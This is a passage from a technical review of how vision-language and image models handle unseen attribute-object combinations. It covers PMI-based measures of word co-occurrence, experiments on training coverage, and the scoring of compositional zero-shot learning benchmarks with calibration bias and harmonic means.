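This left 20,364 pairs made from 87 attributes and 663 objects. The third filter can catch training pictures whose captions leave out the object or the attribute.

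The models had to choose the right attribute and object from about 21,000 combinations. The CLIP models in the paper's main comparison scored between 45.8% and 70.9%, far above chance. A model that had only memorised familiar pairs could not pick the right pair from so many options, provided that the test pairs really are new to it.

Some of the models may have been trained on the test pairs. The caption search covered the public collections LAION, CommonPool, YFCC and Conceptual Captions. It didn't cover OpenAI's private data or WebLI, which were used to train the OpenAI and SigLIP models in the results. OpenAI's models are at the bottom of the range, so there is no sign that any examples of the pairs in their training data gave them an advantage.

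The filters may also favour easy pairs, since they keep a pair only if the generator could draw it convincingly. Each picture shows one main object, so a model can succeed without binding, as in the one-object test by Lewis and colleagues. Abbasi and colleagues also have no matching set of familiar pairs, so their scores show that CLIP models can often name unusual combinations, but not how much the novelty reduces their accuracy.

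### Measuring how unusual a pair is

The third substitute doesn't require any pair to be completely absent from the training data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) measured how strongly words are associated in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, and tested whether CLIP does worse on weakly associated words.

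A simple count of captions would be misleading, because rare pairs usually consist of rare words, which the model may not know. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(c_1, c_2) = \log \frac{p(c_1, c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

Here $p(c_1)$ and $p(c_2)$ are the shares of captions that contain each word, and $p(c_1, c_2)$ is the share that contains both. Qu and Xie divide their counts by slightly different totals, which shifts all the values by the same amount and doesn't change their order.

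Suppose a collection has a million captions, with 20,000 that contain "white" and 5,000 that contain "horse". If the words were independent, about 100 captions would contain both. If 400 actually do, the PMI is $\log 4$, or 1.39. The other rows of this invented example show how PMI differs from a count:

| Words | Captions with each word | Both, by chance | Both, actual | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
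| white, horse | 20,000 and 5,000 | 100 | 400 | 1.39 |
| purple, horse | 2,000 and 5,000 | 10 | 1 | −2.30 |
| striped, zebra | 1,000 and 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 5.30 |
| teal, kayak | 100 and 50 | 0.005 | 0 | undefined |

"Striped" and "zebra" occur together only a tenth as often as "white" and "horse", but their PMI is much higher because both words are rare. "Teal" and "kayak" never occur together, so calculating their PMI would require the logarithm of zero. Qu and Xie add 1 to every pair's count and 10,000 to every word's count so that their scale can include such pairs.

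They chose 200,000 pairs from across this scale. In each pair, one word named an ImageNet class, such as "broom", and the other named something else a picture can show. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, an image generator made a picture from the caption, and CLIP had to identify the ImageNet class in the picture.

CLIP's accuracy rose with PMI, with a correlation of 0.97. It was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest, a relative difference of about 30%. This gap is a better measure of the effect's size than the correlation, which shows how regular the trend is. CLIP classifies each image either correctly or incorrectly, so a correlation this close to 1 must describe average accuracy over groups of images with similar PMI.

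Among four CLIP models trained on the same data, the gap was only slightly smaller for the largest model (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8 points).

Mutual information, the average PMI over all pairs weighted by how often they occur, can also describe a whole training corpus. An earlier paper, *Language Plays a Pivotal Role in the Object-Attribute Compositional Generalization of CLIP* (Abbasi, Samiei and colleagues, 2024), measured a normalised version of it between attributes and objects. It was lowest in LAION-400M, higher in CC-12M and highest in YFCC-15M. Models trained on LAION-400M did best on unusual pairs, followed by those trained on CC-12M and then YFCC-15M, even though YFCC-15M is larger than CC-12M. That fits the idea that strongly associated words are harder to learn separately, but three collections are too few to rule out other differences between them as the cause.

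### Why the two results seem to disagree

Wiedemer and colleagues found that it hardly matters whether CLIP has seen a combination before, while Qu and Xie found that accuracy depends on how unusual the combination is. Both groups tested CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, but they measured different things:

| | Wiedemer and colleagues | Qu and Xie |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the matching photograph or caption | Name one object in the picture |
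| A combination is present in a training example if | the caption names all the objects and a tagger finds them | the caption contains both words |
| Test images | Photographs | Generated pictures |
| Exposure | Seen or unseen | Graded, by PMI |
| Difference in performance | Small | 14 points between the extremes |

The retrieval task is easier because a caption usually contains several clues and the right answer only has to be in the top ten. In Qu and Xie's main test, the model gets only one guess, and the second object in the picture can cause it to guess wrong.

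Generated pictures could exaggerate the effect, because the image generator also learned from data in which some combinations are rare. If it draws brooms badly when they are next to unexpected objects, CLIP's accuracy will fall because of the drawing. Qu and Xie therefore ran a second test in which they pasted a small picture of another object onto real ImageNet photographs. The gap was still 10 points, with a correlation of 0.75, so bad drawing explains at most part of the first result.

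The most important difference is probably whether exposure to a pair is treated as seen-or-unseen or measured by degree. In the invented example above, "purple" and "horse" count as seen because one caption contains both, although they occur together only a tenth as often as chance would predict. "Teal" and "kayak" count as unseen, but nobody would expect to find them together in so small a collection. Sorting pairs into seen and unseen therefore depends heavily on how common each word is, and can hide an effect of unusual pairings.

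Comparing the extremes also makes the effect look larger. If accuracy rose evenly from the lowest-ranked pair to the highest, a gap of 14 points between the top and bottom 5% would mean a gap of only about 7 points between the upper and lower halves.

The measured results are compatible. CLIP can often recognise objects in combinations it has never seen, but it does worse if one of the objects is rare and somewhat worse if the pairing is unusual. The broader conclusions are harder to reconcile. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learned each object independently, but if it had, an unusual pairing shouldn't lower its accuracy. Qu and Xie overstate the role of co-occurrence when they attribute the results to it "rather than an understanding of the individual concepts", because CLIP keeps about 70% of its accuracy even on the most unusual pairs.

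Some of the gap may also come from sensible use of context. A dustpan is evidence that the blurred stick beside it is a broom, and people use such clues too. A model that uses them will be more accurate on common pairings even if it can handle unusual ones.

### Verbs and nouns in video

*Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding* (Guo and Wray, 2026) combines real recordings, a public training corpus and both ways of measuring exposure in a single experiment. The model, EgoVLPv2, was trained on EgoClip, a collection of videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. Guo and Wray parsed EgoClip's narrations to count verbs, nouns and verb–noun pairs, then tested the model on kitchen videos from a later version of EPIC-Kitchens.

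Unlike Wiedemer and colleagues, they found a large gap. The scores below are for finding videos from a description. Mean average precision measures how high the relevant videos rank.

| Description | Test items | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Pair occurs in EgoClip | 8,648 | 24.30 |
| Both words occur, but never as a pair | 713 | 14.92 |
| At least one word never occurs | 307 | 14.98 |

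The model did no better when it had seen both words separately than when it had never seen one of them. The groups may differ in other ways, since unseen pairs tend to involve unusual actions and uncommon words. So Guo and Wray also looked only at seen pairs and tried to predict the model's scores from word frequencies. Adding the frequency of the pair improved the prediction in all four analyses. The share of variation explained rose from 7.3% to 20.3% in the clearest case and from 1.2% to 2.5% in the weakest.

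This makes it less likely that generated images alone produced Qu and Xie's result. It also suggests that the near-equal scores for unseen combinations of objects don't extend to verbs. A horse looks much the same beside a tractor as beside a fence, but cutting an onion looks different from cutting bread. Wiedemer and colleagues left actions out because image taggers can't detect them reliably.

Part of a gap like this can come from a preference for common captions, however. Guo and Wray trained an adapted version of the model with an extra term that raised or lowered each caption's score according to how often its words and word pair occurred in EgoClip. They then compared the same trained model with and without these frequencies, on the task of finding captions for videos:

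| | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without frequencies | 33.94 | 26.14 | 7.80 |
| With frequencies | 34.97 | 24.51 | 10.46 |

The gap grew by a third and the overall score rose from 32.91 to 33.70, but the model was no better at telling "cut onion" from "cut tomato" or "wash onion". Guo and Wray call this task a test of binding, but it only requires recognition, like the choice between "wash cup" and "fill cup". The comparison still shows that a retrieval score can improve when a model favours familiar captions, even if its recognition does not improve.

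### Models whose data nobody can search

Many of today's multimodal models have training data that outsiders can't search at all. One way round this is to assume that all large web collections are roughly alike. Qu and Xie tested LLaVA, a chatbot-style model that receives its image features from CLIP, on questions about pictures. They built one version on a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M and compared it with the public version, which uses OpenAI's CLIP. For both, they used the word counts from LAION-400M:

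| Test | LLaVA with LAION-trained CLIP | LLaVA with OpenAI's CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | 15-point gap | 10-point gap |
| Open-ended questions (VQAv2) | 15-point gap | 13-point gap |

PMI from a public collection therefore predicts the accuracy of a model trained on secret data almost as well. But questions about words that often go together may simply be easier, in which case PMI from any large collection would predict accuracy. The counts also can't show that a particular pair is absent from OpenAI's data.

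In most tests of newer models, researchers use common sense to decide what is rare. For *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of improbable scenes, such as a floating glass of water or a giant cat among city buildings. Five people checked the pictures and questions, after which 4,698 questions remained. The best closed model answered about 60% correctly, compared with 96.04% for people.

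An improbable picture isn't necessarily a new one, though. One of their examples is a black banana, and the web has plenty of photographs of overripe bananas. *ReactBench* (2026) replaces some of this guesswork with counts from annotated images. It calculates the share of an object's examples that have a given attribute,

$$P(a \mid o) = \frac{C(o \cap a)}{C(o)}$$

where $C(o)$ is the number of examples of the object and $C(o \cap a)$ the number with the attribute. It then edits pictures to replace one of the object's most common attributes with a rare one. This gives a better idea of what is unusual, but the annotations still aren't the tested model's own training data.

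A model that fails on pictures of unusual combinations may still be able to combine the concepts. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that training frequencies for the individual models are unavailable, so they test whether the models have an ability that they don't normally use. They tested models on pictures that contradict expectations, such as animals in the wrong colour or a diamond-shaped stop sign, and on ordinary versions, then put 16 solved examples in the prompt and tested the models again.

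The examples in the prompt raised the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, by 27.2 points on the unusual pictures but only 2.9 points on the ordinary ones. For animal colours alone, the gains were 18.9 and 2.3 points. The model's weights didn't change, so it must already have been able to identify many of the colours it had got wrong. It had probably answered with the animal's usual colour. The 4-billion-parameter version gained only 0.3 points on unusual colours, so the examples don't help every model.

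This also affects tests in which one model grades another. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) reports that image generators score lower on 113 rare pairs of concepts than on matched common pairs. The grader was Qwen3-VL 235B, which Wang and colleagues found made more mistakes on unusual pictures unless it had examples to follow. The grader's errors could therefore explain part of the gap in scores.

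A more direct solution is to invent a word, because the tester then controls every example of it. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) describes teaching invented nouns to two small versions of Qwen3-VL and testing whether the models choose singular or plural verbs correctly. No caption in the models' earlier training data could have contained these nouns with any verb. The models did better than chance even when only the images, not the accompanying text, showed whether a noun was singular or plural.

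A tester adapting this method to "white horse" would have to invent a new object as well as a new word, and show the model that object in every colour except white. If the tester only taught the model to call horses "daxes" and then asked for a white dax, the word pair would be new, but the model would already have trained on photographs of white horses.

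## Does the gap close with more data or more training combinations?

More training combinations usually narrow the generalisation gap, while more images of combinations already in the training data help much less. Most of the evidence comes from computer-generated scenes, where researchers can include or leave out any combination. The few results on photographs are harder to interpret, and models failed on the 24 COCO pairs even though their training data contained most of the possible combinations.

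### Filling cells and adding images

Take a grid with four animals down the side and four colours along the top. *Coverage* is the share of its 16 cells that training contains. These invented training sets show how coverage differs from the amount of data:

| Training set | Cells filled | Images per cell | Total images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 15 of 16 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Narrow | 4 of 16 | 375 | 1,500 |
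| Narrow, with more images | 4 of 16 | 1,500 | 6,000 |

The wide set includes every colour-animal pair except white horses. It has three other white animals and horses in three other colours, so a model trained on it has ample opportunity to learn colour and animal separately.

Suppose the narrow set contains only white dogs, brown horses, black cats and grey cows. Every white animal is then a dog, so a model that labels an animal "white" whenever it detects a dog's shape makes no mistakes in training. Thousands more photographs of white dogs would not correct this, but a few of brown dogs might. "White horse" is missing from both sets, but failing on it is much weaker evidence about the model after training on the narrow set than after training on the other.

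### Varying one factor at a time

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of data and the number of training combinations separately, mostly in computer-generated pictures of single objects. Each experiment uses two properties with *n* values each, such as a digit and its colour. Training combines each value with *k* values of the other property, so coverage, the share of possible combinations seen in training, is *k*/*n*. With *n* = 10 and *k* = 2, for example, training contains 20 of the 100 combinations, and every digit appears in two colours.

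The researchers trained an image-recognition network, ResNet-50, from random weights to name both properties. The setup favored the network, because it had a separate output for each property and the researchers chose the version that did best on the test itself.

When each property had three values and each value was paired in training with two values of the other property, accuracy was near 100% on seen combinations but dropped sharply on unseen ones. For digit recognition, it fell by about 78%. Accuracy usually fell much less on one of the two properties than on the other. For example, VL-BERT kept most of its accuracy on nouns in novel pairs but lost about half of it on attribute words.

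Uselis and colleagues used up to four times as many images of the same combinations, but accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on seen ones. However, each value in this experiment had only one partner, as in the narrow set above, so more images of the same combinations could not have shown which property each label referred to.

Two smaller results are better evidence that more images don't solve the problem. On MPI3D, a collection of photographs of real objects in controlled scenes, extra images also didn't help when each value had two partners. In the last two rows below, doubling the number of images lowered a vision transformer's accuracy at 93% coverage, although this is only one comparison.

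| Dataset | Coverage | Training images | ResNet-50, unseen | Vision transformer, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 40% | 60,000 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Coloured digits | 80% | 60,000 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Abstract shapes | 93% | 60,000 | 80.1% | 66.0% |
| Abstract shapes | 93% | 120,000 | not reported | 57.3% |

Doubling the coverage while keeping the number of images fixed raised ResNet-50's accuracy on coloured digits by 29 points. But both networks did worse on the abstract shapes at 93% coverage than on the digits at 80%, so difficulty also depends on what the model has to combine. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* reports that almost every architecture fails on new combinations of shape and size, on every dataset that includes both.

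These scores are also more lenient than pair accuracy because they average the accuracies for the two properties. If the average is $m$, the share of images with both properties right can be as low as $2m - 1$, so an average of 66% could mean a pair accuracy of only 32%.

The number of values matters as well as coverage. When Uselis and colleagues kept *k* fixed and increased *n*, accuracy on unseen combinations rose even though coverage fell (two partners out of four is 50% coverage, while two out of ten is 20%). Coverage alone is therefore not enough to judge how hard a test is. The experiments support the paper's conclusion that variety matters more than the number of images, at least for simple pictures of one object.

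### Representations that add up

Uselis and colleagues explain the benefit of coverage by the way a network represents an image. They call its vectors *linearly factored* if the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector for each concept. Suppose that "white" is (2, 1), "brown" is (5, 0), "horse" is (1, 3) and "dog" is (0, 6). The combinations are then:

| | White | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| **Horse** | (3, 4) | (6, 3) |
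| **Dog** | (2, 7) | (5, 6) |

If white horses are missing from training, the other three cells still determine where they belong:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{white horse}} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{white dog}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{brown horse}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{brown dog}} = (2,7) + (6,3) - (5,6) = (3,4)$$

A network without this structure might place white horses at (6, 4), right next to brown horses. A classifier that had learned colours from the other three cells would then label the white horses brown, even if a retrained classifier could separate white horses from brown ones.

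The paper proves that two partners per value are enough to classify every unseen combination correctly when the vectors are linearly factored. In a ten-by-ten grid, 20 cells would determine the other 80. Each seen combination gives an equation of the form $\mathbf{v}_{ij} = \mathbf{a}_i + \mathbf{b}_j$, where $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}_j$ are the unknown concept vectors. The proof treats these equations as independent, which is not quite right, because adding the same vector to every colour vector and subtracting it from every animal vector leaves all the sums unchanged. This change doesn't affect the predictions for the missing cells, so the conclusion holds.

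The theorem assumes that the network already has linearly factored vectors, but in the experiments, training on two partners per value usually didn't produce them. Below 10% coverage, the networks did no better than chance on unseen combinations. Between 25% and 75%, their vectors contained enough information to identify both properties, but accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60% to 80%. Above 75%, sums of concept vectors explained more than 80% of the variation in the networks' vectors, and accuracy passed 90% on most datasets.

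Networks trained on large image collections have some of this structure. Uselis and colleagues trained small classifiers on the fixed features of such networks, using only some combinations of abstract shapes. As the share of combinations used in training rose from 25% to 93%, accuracy on the rest rose from 70% to 95% with features from a large DINO model, which learned from images without captions. With CLIP's features, accuracy rose from 64% to 84%.

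The same three researchers later argued that this structure is necessary as well as useful (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, 2026). Their proof requires a classifier to give exactly the same probabilities whichever acceptable set of combinations it learns from. They call this requirement an idealisation, and a real model could label every combination correctly without meeting it. They found the structure only partly present in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, and models with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

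Adding vectors works for a picture of one object, but it cannot solve the binding problem, because a sum doesn't record which colour belongs to which animal.

The theorem also implies that a few well-chosen cells can be enough. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result for robots that follow several instructions in a row. After training on a selected quarter of 64 tasks, the robots succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at unseen tasks, compared with 78.6% overall after training on all 64. But the researchers chose the quarter to preserve the relevant pairs of instructions, so only the longer combinations were new, whereas holding out "white horse" removes the pair itself.

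### Drawing the missing combinations

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, asked models to draw unseen combinations instead of recognising them. Diffusion models generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The researchers trained small ones from scratch on computer-generated scenes, using three ten-by-ten grids:

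- the colour of a sphere and the colour of a cube beside it
- the colour of a group of spheres and their number
- the colour of a sphere and its direction from a brown sphere

They withheld 0, 10, 30, 50 or 80 of the 100 combinations and trained on 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 images. When they withheld more combinations, they added images of the remaining ones to keep the total about the same. Automatic classifiers then checked 50 generated images for each combination.

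Accuracy on unseen combinations fell in all three grids as the researchers withheld more combinations from training. Larger training sets raised accuracy but did not stop the decline, and neither did longer training. The paper plots these accuracies but does not give the values. Accuracy fell least for the colours of two objects and most for directions. With half of the combinations missing from training, the models tended to replace a colour with a similar one or draw one sphere too many or too few, whereas their errors in direction followed no clear pattern.

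The steepness of the decline is hard to attribute to coverage alone, because each step also added new combinations to the test. The order of removal also matters. In the first grid, the first ten combinations removed were those in which both objects had the same colour, such as a red sphere and a red cube, so the models never saw matching colours. That gap is more systematic than ten scattered cells. In a version with everyday objects, the first pairs removed were two of the same thing, such as two laptops. This may be partly why the models often drew only one object for unseen pairs in that version.

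In tests with simple shapes, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found that models trained on many combinations with few images of each did better than models trained on few combinations with many images of each. A model trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels drew 96.8% of the new sizes within that range correctly, but only 51.5% of the sizes outside it. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference to accuracy outside the range.

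### Answering questions about several objects

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, trained models on progressively fewer combinations while keeping the test the same. In their CLEVRTex dataset, an object has one of eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials, for 192 combinations. They reserved a fifth of these for the test and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of the 192, always with 40,000 images. Each scene contains three to six objects, and a model answers questions about them.

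They compared two kinds of image representation. A *dense* representation has a vector for each small patch of the image, 256 in all for DINOv2. An *object-centric* representation compresses these into seven vectors, ideally one for each object and one for the background. A question-answering network, either small or large, then takes the vectors as input. The table shows accuracy on scenes with unseen combinations. In the last column, a large network received a correct list of every object's properties instead of an image.

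| Coverage | Dense, small network | Object-centric, small network | Dense, large network | Object-centric, large network | True properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% | 99.2% |
| 40% | 58.8% | 71.2% | 70.3% | 73.3% | 97.5% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% | 76.2% |

With the dense representation and the large network, the gap between seen and unseen combinations grew from 5.5 points at 80% coverage to 37.5 points at 20%. A network that received the questions without the images was right about 42% of the time, so at 20% coverage the images added little.

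With the small network, the object-centric representation always did better. With the large one, it did worse at 80% coverage, better at 40% and about the same at 20%. Dividing a scene into objects can therefore make up for some missing combinations, but not for most of the grid.

The last column shows a problem besides poor vision. At 20% coverage, the network given the correct list of properties answered 99.6% of questions about familiar combinations correctly, but only 76.2% of those about unseen ones. It didn't have to recognise anything, so its errors on unseen combinations must come from how it had learned to use the properties.

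More images helped when they showed enough different combinations. Nearly all the models did at least as well with about 16,000 images at the highest coverage level as with 40,000 at the middle level. With few images, though, coverage made little difference. On MOVi-C, a dataset of household objects, the three coverage levels gave similar results up to about 8,000 images.

Kapl and colleagues also found that training on the same percentage of possible combinations can make the test hard on one dataset and easy on another. Super-CLEVR, a dataset of vehicles, has 2,688 possible combinations, and models trained on 20% of them handled unseen combinations about as well as seen ones. The researchers had to reduce coverage to between 10% and 1% to make the test difficult. One reason may be that 20% of Super-CLEVR is over 500 objects, while 20% of CLEVRTex is about 38. The researchers also point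 out that some of a vehicle's properties matter more than others for the questions.

### Very low coverage in realistic images

*Decomposed Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest test of low coverage on real images. The model has to outline every object that fits a description, such as "flat roof industrial building" in a satellite image. The researchers kept only four combinations of roof and use: hipped and residential, gable and commercial, flat and industrial, and other and public. Each roof type and each use is in only one combination, much like the white dogs and brown horses above.

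They also used PACO, a collection with a much wider range of objects, and kept a random tenth of the pairs of attributes such as colour and material. The table compares SAM3, an existing segmentation model that they trained further on these data, with their modified version. The scores are average precision out of 100.

| Images | Model | Seen combinations | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
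| Satellite images | SAM3 | 15.0 | 4.0 |
| Satellite images | Modified SAM3 | 16.8 | 7.1 |
| PACO | SAM3 | 42.2 | 37.9 |
| PACO | Modified SAM3 | 43.2 | 39.2 |

SAM3 lost 73% of its score on unseen combinations in the satellite images but only 10% on PACO, where training also covered few combinations. The difference may come from SAM3's earlier training, which probably included many everyday objects in various colours and materials but fewer roofs seen from above. The random tenth of pairs used for training in PACO may also have shown many attributes with more than one object.

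The buildings with unseen combinations may be harder to outline. The ratios in the paper imply that SAM3 scored about 7.5 when the description gave only the harder of the two attributes, half its score on seen pairs. If these buildings are harder to outline, much of the drop from 15.0 on seen pairs to 4.0 on unseen pairs would not come from combining attributes.

The split may also leak, because many training descriptions name only one attribute, and the paper's account of the labels suggests that some of the images they describe show held-out combinations. For example, a commercial building with a hipped roof could stay in training as a "hipped roof building", just as photographs of white horses stay in COCO under captions that omit the colour.

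The modified model improved without any new training combinations. It processes each attribute separately and multiplies the probabilities that a region fits each part of the description. If these are 0.9 for "building", 0.9 for "flat roof" and 0.1 for "industrial", their average is 0.63 but their product is 0.08, so multiplying gives a low score to a region that fails one condition. When SAM3 processed the attributes separately but averaged the probabilities, it scored 5.3 on unseen combinations, compared with 7.1 for the full method.

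### Why coverage doesn't explain the 24 pairs

The COCO split withholds few word pairs. Its 12 nouns and 13 attribute words can form 156 pairs, so removing one group of six leaves 96% of them, and removing all 24 leaves 85%. Some pairs, such as "bus eats", have no examples anyway. Even if that is true of half the 156, training still covers 92% of the rest with one group removed and 69% with all 24 pairs removed. COCO's captions also contain many other nouns and adjectives, from which a model can learn that colours and objects vary independently.

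In the experiments by Uselis and colleagues, networks with this much coverage usually got at least 60% of unseen combinations right, and often over 90%. On COCO, Bottom-Up with one group missing and VL-BERT with all 24 pairs missing each lost more than three quarters of their accuracy. The networks trained on simple images kept most of their accuracy at similar coverage, although the scores are not directly comparable.

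Changes to the method also raised the COCO scores without adding any training combinations. The captioning model BUTR scored twice as high on held-out pairs after reordering its candidate captions. The same pairs were missing from its training data before and after, so their absence cannot account for the whole failure.

One likely reason for the difference is that the networks in the 2025 experiments had separate outputs for colour and shape, so choosing one didn't influence the other. In a captioning model, each word affects the next. The COCO data is also very uneven, with hundreds of photographs for some pairs and only a few for others, whereas the artificial datasets have the same number of images for each training pair.

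Low coverage may still contribute to the gap for particular words. "Big" and "small" are the only size words in the split, so holding out "small table" removes half of the size words for tables, and removing all 24 pairs leaves no size words for cats or planes. To measure the effect, a researcher could remove 6, 24 or 48 pairs from COCO, keep the number of training photographs the same, and test every model on the same six pairs.

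## Do other ways of withholding combinations give the same verdict?

In most tests that withhold combinations, models do worse on the new ones, but how much worse they do and which model does best vary from test to test. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, ranked six kinds of model on 18 splits of text data, and the rankings had little in common. The differences come partly from scoring, partly from how researchers choose the test combinations, and partly from what kind of combination is new.

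### Naming an attribute and an object

Much of the work on unseen pairs in images uses labels instead of captions. In *compositional zero-shot learning*, a model classifies each picture by one attribute and one object, such as "sliced bread". "Zero-shot" means training contained no pictures with that label. The MIT-States collection has 115 attributes, 245 objects and about 53,000 images. Researchers usually train models on 1,262 of its pairs and test them on 400 of those pairs and 400 unseen ones.

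Early tests let the model choose only among unseen pairs, which makes the task too easy. A model trained on fresh bread but not on sliced bread may score "fresh bread" highest for a picture of a sliced loaf, but the mistake won't show if "fresh bread" isn't an allowed answer. Purushwalkam, Nickel and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Driven Modular Networks for Zero-Shot Compositional Learning*, also allowed training pairs as answers and tested models on pictures of both seen and unseen pairs. Simple baselines then matched or beat the leading methods.

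A longer list creates another problem, because models differ in how strongly they favour seen pairs. Ordinary training pushes the scores of unseen pairs down, while one of the methods in the 2019 comparison had the opposite bias. Purushwalkam and colleagues therefore add a number $b$, the *calibration bias*, to the score of every unseen pair. If $s(x,c)$ is the model's score for pair $c$ on picture $x$, the model's answer is

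$$\hat{c}_b(x) = \arg\max_c \left( s(x,c) + b \cdot [c \text{ is unseen}] \right)$$

where the bracket is 1 for an unseen pair and 0 for a seen one. A very low $b$ rules out all unseen pairs, and a very high $b$ rules out all seen ones.

Suppose that a model has trained on brown horses and white dogs, and the test also includes white horses and brown dogs. These are invented scores for four pictures:

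| Picture | Best seen pair | Best unseen pair | Answer switches to the unseen pair when $b$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown horse | brown horse, 0.9 | white horse, 0.6 | 0.3 |
| White dog | white dog, 0.8 | brown dog, 0.3 | 0.5 |
| White horse | brown horse, 0.7 | white horse, 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Brown dog | white dog, 0.8 | brown dog, 0.4 | 0.4 |

Without bias, the model gets both unseen pairs wrong. Raising the bias $b$ corrects them one at a time, but eventually makes the model get seen pairs wrong. The *harmonic mean* of the accuracy on seen pairs, $S$, and the accuracy on unseen pairs, $U$, is $2SU/(S+U)$, which is high only if both are high.

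| $b$ | Seen accuracy | Unseen accuracy | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 50% | 66.7% |
| 0.35 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Plotting seen accuracy against unseen accuracy gives a curve, in this case a staircase. The area under it is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Papers usually report this area, the highest harmonic mean of the two accuracies, and the highest value of each.

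The area looks low even for good models because it can't exceed the product of the two best accuracies. A baseline in *FlowComposer* (2026) has a best seen accuracy of 49.3% and a best unseen accuracy of 52.5% on MIT-States. Their product is 25.9%, so the baseline's area of 22.1% is close to the maximum for those accuracies.

Subtracting one accuracy from the other doesn't give a generalisation gap, because each comes from a different value of $b$. The baseline's accuracy is higher on unseen pairs, but that figure comes from a very high $b$, with which the model chooses among 400 unseen pairs. The figure for seen pairs comes from a very low $b$, with which it chooses among 1,262 seen pairs. The harmonic mean of 39.2% is a better guide because it uses a single value of $b$. It is still somewhat optimistic, since researchers choose the best $b$ using the test results.

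### Current scores and what CLIP already knows

*Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (Liu, Li and Niu, 2026) reports some of the most recent scores. Its model estimates what sliced bread looks like by starting with sliced tomato, subtracting fresh tomato and adding fresh bread. This arithmetic works for linearly factored vectors, but the model applies it to the differences between image and text vectors.

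| Collection | Best unseen accuracy | Best harmonic mean | Area, closed world | Area, open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | 55.4% | 40.9% | 24.3% | 8.3% |
| C-GQA | 42.8% | 35.4% | 17.3% | 4.4% |
| UT-Zappos (shoes) | 77.8% | 58.0% | 45.5% | 35.4% |

The first three score columns are for the *closed world*, which *DIFFCZSL* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) defines as a list of only the seen pairs and the unseen pairs in the test. In the *open world*, the model can combine any attribute with any object, which gives 278,362 possible pairs for C-GQA. Liu and colleagues first filter out implausible pairs. Scores are much lower in the open world, which shows how much a short list helps.

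In 2019, the best model of Purushwalkam and colleagues had an area under the curve of 2.9% on MIT-States, compared with 24.3% for the best model in 2026. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that models have become much better at combining words, because the 2019 model used an image network trained on ImageNet, while the 2026 model builds on CLIP, whose web training data almost certainly included examples of sliced bread.

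*Structure-aware Prompt Adaptation* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that suggests how much CLIP's earlier training contributes. Some of the test's unseen pairs use words from the benchmark's training set, and others use two words that are both missing from it. A model that learned its words only from the benchmark should fail on the second kind. The table averages results for six older methods and four that use CLIP.

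| Collection | Methods | Both words in training | Neither word in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | Without CLIP | 20.1% | 1.5% |
| MIT-States | With CLIP | 25.9% | 23.7% |
| C-GQA | Without CLIP | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| C-GQA | With CLIP | 18.7% | 7.1% |

On MIT-States, the CLIP methods do almost as well when neither word appears in the benchmark's training data. They must be relying heavily on what CLIP had already learned, so their accuracy on "unseen" pairs is weak evidence that they can combine words they have only seen apart. The benchmark is still useful for comparing methods that start from the same CLIP model.

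The area can also hide a change in accuracy on one kind of pair, much as a phrase-level average can hide one on one kind of word. Duan and colleagues' addition to the CLIP methods raised accuracy on pairs of two new words from 23.7% to 27.9% on MIT-States, but it raised the area only from 10.8% to 11.1%.

These measures don't suit chatbot-style models, which write an answer instead of scoring every pair on a list, so a tester has no score to add $b$ to. *Progressive Reasoning with Primitive Correction for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) therefore reports plain accuracy on seen and unseen pairs, which makes its results hard to compare with most earlier results.

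### Keeping the words equal while the combinations change

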